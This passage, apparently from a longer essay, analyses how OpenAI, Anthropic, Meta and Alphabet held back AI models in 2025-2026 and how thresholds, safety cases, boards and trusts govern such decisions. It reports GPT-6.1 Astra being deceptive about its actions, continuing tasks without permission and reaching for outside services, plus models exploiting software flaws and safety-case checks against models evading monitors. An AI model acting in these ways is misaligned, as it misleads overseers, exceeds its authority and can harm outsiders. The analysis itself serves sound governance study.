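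OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm, and released the product with two layers of automatic monitoring for dangerous biology. OpenAI later explained in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. In the invented example, OpenAI would be the company with the effective threshold of 45.

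We don't know of any sales that either company lost by waiting, but that doesn't show the thresholds failed. OpenAI says it starts work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, so a company that plans well may have them ready by launch. Both decisions still count as safety shifts, though inexpensive ones, because they required staff time and computing power. We can learn little from them about whether a company would wait if its safeguards weren't ready.

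### Astra reaches the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was following its 2025 approach to biology and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet tighter security requirements.

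OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests run by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a web page.

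OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened its protections. In tests with users trying to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. At release, OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. It also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* noted that businesses can now buy only a version that is deliberately a step behind what the labs know their models can do.

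The threshold explains these limits on customers better than the attack on Hugging Face does. That attack involved no customers, so it gave OpenAI a reason to contain its models but hardly any reason to stop security professionals from using one of them.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate standards for a Critical model. OpenAI paused some training and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It may have specified the standards by then, in which case the framework allowed the work. But neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's August post gives a date for the standards, so outsiders can't check.

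OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, eleven days after the warning about Astra, it was still promising a revision. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI was therefore still working out its rules for Critical models about two weeks before it released one.

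### Two decisions without a clear threshold

Anthropic gave up more with Claude Mythos, probably including much of its lead, by withholding it from general release for about four months. Selected organizations could use Mythos for defensive security work through a program called Glasswing.

This decision is hard to attribute to a written threshold. In 2025, Anthropic's policy attached fixed consequences to weapons capabilities but treated skill at cyberattacks only as something to investigate. Anthropic's executives appear to have made this sacrifice, the largest of the four so far, on their own judgment, which also left them free to end it whenever they chose.

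Anthropic again limited a Mythos model to chosen organizations in September, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The post also describes Washington "pulling the plug" on Mythos in June and the government staying involved when access returned in July, so the September restriction may not have been entirely voluntary.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI cancelled its release in late September, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment. The new model was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services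 when that might be unsafe.

None of this involves a new dangerous capability. The framework could still have mattered indirectly. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards against its own misbehavior, and OpenAI can use evidence that the model is honest and follows instructions as one of them. If GPT-6.1 had its predecessor's hacking skills but less restraint, the same outer safeguards might no longer have been enough. But Jain's quoted explanation was about alignment tests, and OpenAI already had a separate check of this kind. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that could block Astra and similar models from internal use.

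Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. By that account, it was more like fixing a bug than changing strategy toward safety. But in November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back to meet its safety standards.

Both descriptions can be true. Dishonesty mostly hurts customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix it, but an agent that uses outside services without permission can also hurt people who are not customers. The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI competitively, because Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was already ahead. But OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model for further RL training, so it could keep much of the work.

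| Model | Reason given or likely | What customers lost | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Couldn't rule out a weapons threshold | Some answers on weapons-related science | None |
| ChatGPT agent | Couldn't rule out High in biology | Some answers on biology | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Advanced security features, for most | Several weeks |
| Claude Mythos | Executives' judgment about cyberattacks | The whole model, for most | About four months |
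| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | The whole model | Release cancelled |

In these five cases, customers lost least where a published threshold applied. This may be because thresholds give companies time to prepare, so they rarely need to hold back an entire product, or because companies write thresholds they expect to meet. Five cases are too few to establish which explanation is right, but the table is evidence against the idea that companies accept large sacrifices only when a written rule requires them.

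### Letting rivals loosen the rule

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. It rolled back that promise in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Axios noted when OpenAI slowed work on Astra. The new version commits Anthropic to a delay only if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals.

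Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the world might become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. Under its old promise, Anthropic would delay however much that raised its risk of losing its lead. Under the new one, it will delay only when it is far enough ahead that the added risk is small. The new promise is more realistic about what a company will do under pressure, but it requires no delay in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners.

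Critics objected that Anthropic no longer had a fixed point at which it had to stop. Chris Painter of METR warned in Time magazine that danger might rise gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The timing also weakens confidence in such promises generally. A pledge to pause requires no sacrifice while models are too weak to trigger it, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were becoming much more capable.

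Anthropic nevertheless held back Mythos that spring and delayed pretraining in November, both under the weaker policy. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI still had a rule calling for a halt, but it stopped only part of its work. The companies' written frameworks are therefore a poor guide to how much they gave up in 2026, although Anthropic might have done even more under its old promise.

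OpenAI had made its own allowance for rivals in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

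OpenAI reasons that safeguards on one model do little good if an attacker can use another. Suppose its safeguards stop 90 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop only 50 percent. If both models are equally capable and equally easy to get, attackers will use the rival's, and OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 60 percent adds little danger. The argument fails if OpenAI's model is better at helping with attacks, because attackers would switch back to it once its safeguards were weaker. A third company could use the same argument to lower its safeguards to OpenAI's new level, so standards could drift down toward those of the least careful developer, even if each company stays slightly more careful than another.

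*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure. OpenAI published the framework shortly after reports that it had cut the time spent on safety reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of the framework, replied that automated testing had helped the company strike a good balance.

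The clause's best protection is the requirement to announce any change, which would let customers and reporters see OpenAI weakening its safeguards. But when the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary launch, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and the framework doesn't require an announcement if that risk changes the decision. *Path to Astra* doesn't cite a rival's conduct to justify releasing Astra, so the clause may so far have mattered mainly as an option held in reserve.

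### A written argument before training

A capability threshold lets work continue until a test suggests danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that a system is safe enough before going further. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as a tool for governments and for companies regulating themselves. Some companies had already accepted a narrower version. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment by Anthropic to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

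A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. Apollo Research is assessing four such claims at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests don't provoke models into doing so.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
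- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

One attempt in the company's logs would refute the third claim, and reviewers would know which part of the argument had failed. A safety case also holds only for the context it was written for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes this limit in its definition of a safety case. So a good case for training a model in a sealed cluster wouldn't justify selling the model.

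OpenAI's September guidelines apply this approach to frontier RL training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the technical measures. Developers would penalize models for exploiting flaws in their tests and block a run if a model recognized too often that it was being tested. They would withhold a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, because the model might otherwise learn to hide its plans. They would also record their agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit afterward. The guidelines don't cover internal use or release.

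ITHome reported that several senior people, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time, a rule that might have saved some of the two hours allegedly lost in September.

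Mowshowitz thought full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, though he doubted that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted any attempt by a model to misbehave to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. He also worried about relying on lists of known risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, explains that worry more fully in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It argues that no list of warning signs can be complete, because a system that surpasses people may fail in ways nobody could have anticipated. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk to society and stop whenever that exceeds the expected benefit. That would be a better rule, but nobody can make the estimate.

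OpenAI has made the requirement difficult for its own staff to ignore. Control Room requires an approved safety case, and the company continually checks whether anyone is running models outside that system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters in August that teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But all the executives with a veto work for OpenAI, which wants the run to go ahead and can change what it asks them to check.

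The requirement would bind OpenAI only if a reviewer could reject a safety case and executives couldn't overturn that decision. OpenAI would also have to publish the criteria before the run, because a company that sets them late can fit them to the model it has. Anthropic's change to its security standard in 2025 and OpenAI's unfinished rules for Astra illustrate the problem. It would also help if OpenAI and its rivals used the same criteria. Mowshowitz reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, and that body could write them.

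Companies would also have to face a penalty for going ahead without an adequate safety case. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar point about a blueprint for governing frontier AI, arguing that liability for severe harm would give the blueprint's other obligations consequences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety documentation modeled partly on nuclear power and aviation, because secrecy makes it hard to establish who is liable when something goes wrong. A written safety case could help establish liability even if its conclusion was wrong, by showing a court what the company knew before it went ahead.

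In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to enact safety and security requirements. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has offered to help develop standards, but it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

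## Boards and corporate structure

OpenAI's board of directors can replace the executives who can veto a training run. Who chooses a company's directors, and whom they answer to, could therefore affect whether it holds back a product.

To stop a dangerous product, a board needs the legal right to do so and enough information to know when. The directors must also be able to keep their seats, keep the company in business and make the decision stand. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove their chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job within a week.

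### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a business that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled that business. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Altman had helped design this structure.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors and employees had no vote, but they had other leverage. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers it depended on, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to accept unless the directors resigned.

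Venture capitalists also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees held valuable shares, and his removal put in doubt a sale that would have let them cash some in. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. If they had held out, they might have kept full control of the company but lost nearly all its staff.

The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous product. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Losing a chief executive also upsets employees far more than a six-week product delay would. Still, if a chief executive refuses to delay, the board's last resort is to dismiss him, and everyone at OpenAI knows that the earlier dismissal was reversed.

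The old board had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI had considered ChatGPT a modest research preview, which may explain why nobody told the directors before the launch, when they could still have objected.

### OpenAI's restructuring and its safety committee

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. It completed the restructuring that October, and the business became a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company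 affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 percent and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The attorneys general obtained several terms that bear on safety:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
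- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The rule about the mission is unusually strong, because an ordinary public benefit corporation still has to weigh lost sales and the loss of its lead against the harm a delay would prevent. Under the rule, OpenAI's directors would count all of the harm, L, in the cost comparison and ignore the company's lost profits. They might still care about losing the lead if they thought a less careful rival would take it.

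The committee formally passes the first test easily. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member, then removed him that September and made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. But when the restructuring took effect, the foundation overseeing the company had almost the same directors as the company itself.

It is harder to show that the committee has used its power. Altman announced the August pause, and he and OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. These were the company's largest decisions of 2026, but in those statements neither executive credited the committee with them or described it overruling managers who wanted to go ahead. The committee may have pressed executives in private, or they may have expected it to object. But a halt that management also wanted isn't evidence that the committee could impose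 one over management's objections.

The terms may not last either. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who said that if the company's structure lowers its share price, they would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. In that case, investors would have weakened the board through the share price, without confronting it.

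### Anthropic's trust

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. On the weekend after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. He meant to reassure them, but people who want an independent check on the company might have found his answer less reassuring.

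Anthropic's check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust", which its trustees manage to pursue a goal, whereas most trusts look after money for particular people. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

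The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

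Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes, all holders together | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | None |
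| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust's power over products is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't directly dismiss Amodei. It also has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them. That could work against a company that was careless for months, but it may be too slow to stop a single launch, which can go from approval to release in days.

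The right to choose most of the directors also doesn't guarantee a majority of votes. In early October 2026 the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been vacant since May. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive breaks ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's study of the company's charter. So if the two groups had disagreed about a launch, Amodei could have decided it, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have prevented this by filling the vacant seat.

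The trustees have some right to information. The company must notify them before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Under the safety policy in force in 2025, executives also had to share their reasoning with the board and the trust before going ahead with a model that had reached a new capability threshold. The board had to consult the trust before approving any changes to the policy, so both presumably had a chance to object before February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

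The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Drug companies have long needed approval before selling their products. But Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating committee, because the trust's control exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's independence rules.

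### The founders' share, and who can overrule the trust

The founders' single Class F share decides most questions put to a general shareholder vote, including who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can control it. If they can't agree, the share follows the public's votes. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

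The seven founders own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or roughly 10 percent of the company, going by the figures in Financial Express. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company but just over half of the general votes. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote them out over either a costly delay or a reckless launch.

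Critics doubted the trust's power long before the share offering. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, so that the company could correct a bad design.

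The charter seemed to give the trust more protection than that. In the version loops studied, the company couldn't convert the trust's special shares into ordinary ones unless the trust agreed. From this, loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier reading of the charter, described the same protection as so strong that it "seems crazy".

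According to Mowshowitz, the share prospectus lets Anthropic's founders and employees together overrule the trust. At OpenAI, employees helped defeat the board by threatening to resign, and investors threatened to fund them elsewhere. Anthropic's employees have formal votes on some matters, but its strategic partners have almost none, so the trust is much safer from Amazon and Google than OpenAI's directors were from Microsoft, at least in a vote. The trust is weakest when the founders and staff agree, which they might well do if the trustees tried to hold back a model that the company had spent a year building.

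Letting insiders overrule the trust is not necessarily a mistake, because trustees can be wrong too and nobody outside the trust elects them. If they installed directors who ignored a danger that the company's own engineers could see, a vote by founders and staff might be the only quick remedy. The arrangement works well only if insiders are more cautious than the trustees.

Partners can also influence a developer without holding votes. A cloud company that supplies a developer's chips can raise prices or favor another customer, and Anthropic buys a lot of computing from both Amazon and Google. Its share structure would not stop either company from using that leverage, as Microsoft used its own in 2023.

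### Founder control at Meta and Alphabet

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also have founders who can outvote all other shareholders, but no trust or foundation chooses their directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 60 percent of Meta's votes with about an eighth of its shares, and is both chairman and chief executive. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, although neither runs the company day to day.

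Meta's directors have the same legal right to stop a product as any other board, but Zuckerberg, the founder, can replace them at the next board election, which makes it hard for them to do more than advise caution. He can also ignore shareholders who want more caution. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists on the subject.

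Founder control can also produce restraint quickly. When Zuckerberg decided to delay Muse, he didn't need to fear a shareholder revolt. But such a company's caution depends almost entirely on one person's judgment. Anthropic spreads the same kind of power among seven people, who are close colleagues and chose each other.

Investors do not seem to mind founders keeping voting control. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These figures suggest that a developer can raise money without giving investors the votes to overturn a delay. They don't show that founder control improves returns, because founders of the most promising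 companies can demand better terms.

| Company | Right to stop a product | Information | Surviving the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety committee can halt a release | Committee chair attends company board meetings | Board failed in 2023 over a dismissal; no known contested halt since |
| Anthropic | Board can; trust can only change directors | Trust has notice of some major actions | Protected from outside investors, but not from founders and staff together |
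| Meta | Board can, but one founder can replace it | Depends on management | Only if Zuckerberg accepts it |
| Alphabet | Board can, but two founders can replace it | Depends on management | Only if Page and Brin accept it |

### The legal duty to watch

Delaware law also gives directors a reason to seek information. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, under a doctrine named after a 1996 case, *Caremark*. They must show that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for monitoring the company's main legal risks, or set one up and knowingly ignored its warnings. Carelessness isn't enough, and for years judges dismissed nearly all such suits early.

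In 2015, listeria in products from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, killed three people. The company recalled everything it sold and nearly ran out of money. A shareholder alleged that the directors had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems to them. Managers had received several worrying test results, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

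Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient because managers handled those things, and the directors themselves had to make an effort to oversee safety. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and it let the suit proceed. The standard is still low, since a board that sets up a mediocre system in good faith will usually meet it.

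The Boeing suit applied this reasoning to the 737 MAX. Pension funds alleged that before the first crash the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way to hear about it from managers. They also alleged that the directors treated the crash mainly as a publicity problem. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claims against the directors to go ahead on both grounds, treating the missing system as a failure of oversight in itself and the first crash as a warning that the directors had allegedly ignored.

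Two months later the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing promised to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. Insurers paid the money, which went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The directors paid nothing, and the sum was about 1.3 percent of Boeing's estimate of the grounding's cost, so fear of such a suit probably adds little to the financial reasons a board already has for avoiding a disaster. It may do more to make directors ask for safety reports and keep minutes.

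### Whether the duty reaches an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and the safety of their models is at least as central to them as safe ice cream was to Blue Bell. But Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety regulations, and Delaware judges have been much more reluctant to blame directors for overlooking a danger that no law required the company to control.

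The closest precedent may be SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to reach thousands of its customers. Shareholders alleged that the directors had neglected cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, partly because the company had not broken a law in a way that could be traced to the board. Board committees were also responsible for cybersecurity, even if they had overseen it poorly.

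An AI developer's directors could rely on similar arguments if a model caused harm that no statute addressed. New laws would weaken that defense. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board that never asked whether its company was complying would look more like Blue Bell's.

OpenAI's directors would have had a decent defense against a shareholder suit over the summer of 2026, because they had a safety committee and the warning signs in May may never have reached it. The attack on Hugging Face weakened that defense. Like the Lion Air crash for Boeing's board, it was a warning they could hardly overlook. If they had then let training continue unchanged and another attack had followed, a shareholder could have argued that they knowingly ignored the warning. The August pause protected the directors from that claim, as well as protecting the public.

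Public benefit corporation status gives the public less protection than the name suggests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. People whom the company harms can't sue it for balancing public and shareholder interests badly. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need to own either 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 percent of Anthropic would cost $30 billion, so the lower threshold would be $2 million, which many pension funds could afford.

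A court will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a reasonable person could have reached. A board that delays a model for safety reasons should pass that test easily. The law supports safety mostly by protecting directors who already want to be cautious, since a board that launches a model after reading a long report on the risks should pass just as easily.

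### The case for independent boards

Those who think independent boards produce safety shifts are relying on a chain of claims, each of which can fail separately.

The argument for directors who don't profit from a launch is that they will give more weight to the harm it might do. This is plausible, because a trustee without shares gains nothing when the share price rises. But directors can have other reasons to agree with management, such as friendship, gratitude for the appointment or a wish to avoid a fight. They may also lack the knowledge to tell a dangerous model from a merely impressive one. An AI researcher could do this more easily, but most people with that knowledge work for the developers or hope to.

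The argument also assumes that directors will find out about problems in time. They get most of their information from the executives they are meant to check, and at OpenAI even managers missed the signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Directors who rely on a summary from the team that wants to launch are in much the same position as Boeing's directors were. A board could instead hire its own technical staff or hear directly from embedded evaluators.

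Directors must also have the authority to act on what they learn. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, whereas Anthropic's trust cannot. The trust's defenders can argue that choosing directors is the more durable power, because executives have a reason to listen to trustees who could replace the board. That threat is less credible while founders and employees can overrule the trustees.

A board's decision to delay a product may not last. The strongest evidence for this is the reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023, although a single case about a dismissal can't show that every delay would be reversed. A board would probably do better with a short, well-explained delay, especially if it had published the conditions beforehand and some of the company's own researchers agreed with it. OpenAI's directors gave employees very little explanation in 2023, which made it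 easier for Altman's supporters to offer their own.

A board must meet all four requirements to stop a dangerous launch. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each one, it would succeed only about 41 percent of the time. The true figure could be higher because the chances are not independent, since a board with good information will also find it easier to defend its decision. But a company that strengthens only its directors' legal rights may gain very little if they still depend on management for information.

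Finally, the board must make a difference, meaning that management would otherwise have gone ahead. This claim has the least evidence behind it. Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay himself, and OpenAI's executives took responsibility for its pauses. Supporters of independent boards can answer that executives drop plans they expect directors to reject, so there is no vote to record. If so, companies with independent boards should still delay more often than those without. OpenAI and Anthropic did visibly delay more than Meta in 2026, but they also had more serious incidents and more capable models. Meta also delayed Muse, although no director there could have forced Zuckerberg to wait.

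## Investors, customers and employees

A board that wants to delay a model still depends on investors for capital, customers for revenue and employees for labor, and any of them can leave. In 2023, OpenAI's staff successfully threatened to leave, but they did so to bring back a chief executive, not to stop a product. All three groups have pushed developers both toward caution and away from it.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

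Anthropic was the first major frontier developer to sell shares to the public, so it was also the first to tell public investors, in its prospectus, what safety might cost them. The company warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also described its safety work as resource-intensive, with an uncertain return, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article that relays reporting by Reuters. Yet Anthropic also told investors that the market would reward safe systems. Both could be true, since a reputation for safety may attract business customers even if an extra month of testing earns nothing.

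Anthropic told buyers on the cover of its prospectus that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can't consider profit alone. A shareholder who loses money because of a delay therefore can't easily claim to have expected the company to always put profit first.

But Anthropic also gave investors reasons to expect speed. It said that new models drive customers' use of its services, and it described a steady run of overlapping launches as a normal part of its business. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Five weeks later, Amodei called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Limits that applied to every developer wouldn't necessarily hurt Anthropic's position, but an investor who had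 bought shares because of the plan in the prospectus might be surprised when the chief executive asked Congress to restrict it.

Anthropic has also committed to spending heavily on computing power. International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* put its purchase commitments and leases at about $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year of September 30. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter pace, it would total about $68 billion over that year. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had already made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing.

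These commitments make waiting more expensive. A factory that stops work saves on materials, but Anthropic must pay for much of its computing even if that computing goes unused. A delay that costs it $100 million in sales therefore reduces its profit by nearly $100 million. In the cost comparison, this raises c for every week of delay.

The prospectus gives investors much less information about harm to other people than about harm to Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, pointed out that it presents dangers such as rogue agents and lost jobs as possible costs to the company. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement," that would account for the harm to workers and other outsiders. The prospectus's narrow focus is unsurprising, because a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares.

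### How investors received the sale

Before the sale, some observers expected investors to punish caution. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted in June that analysts might consider Anthropic "too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow releases or limit the company's earnings from its best models.

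Investors still bought eagerly. Anthropic had planned to sell shares at $70 to $78 each, but priced them at $83 and raised about $81.3 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and ended the day near $97. They later fell below $83, then recovered, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

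In public, investors' and analysts' doubts were mostly about price. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* put Anthropic's value at about 40 times its sales over the previous year and quoted an analyst who thought the price already assumed most of the planned growth. Investors had discussed a valuation of $2 trillion in the summer, but by late October they expected about $1.5 trillion, after growth had slowed. They still bought despite the warnings about safety costs, though we can't tell whether they would have paid more for a less cautious company.

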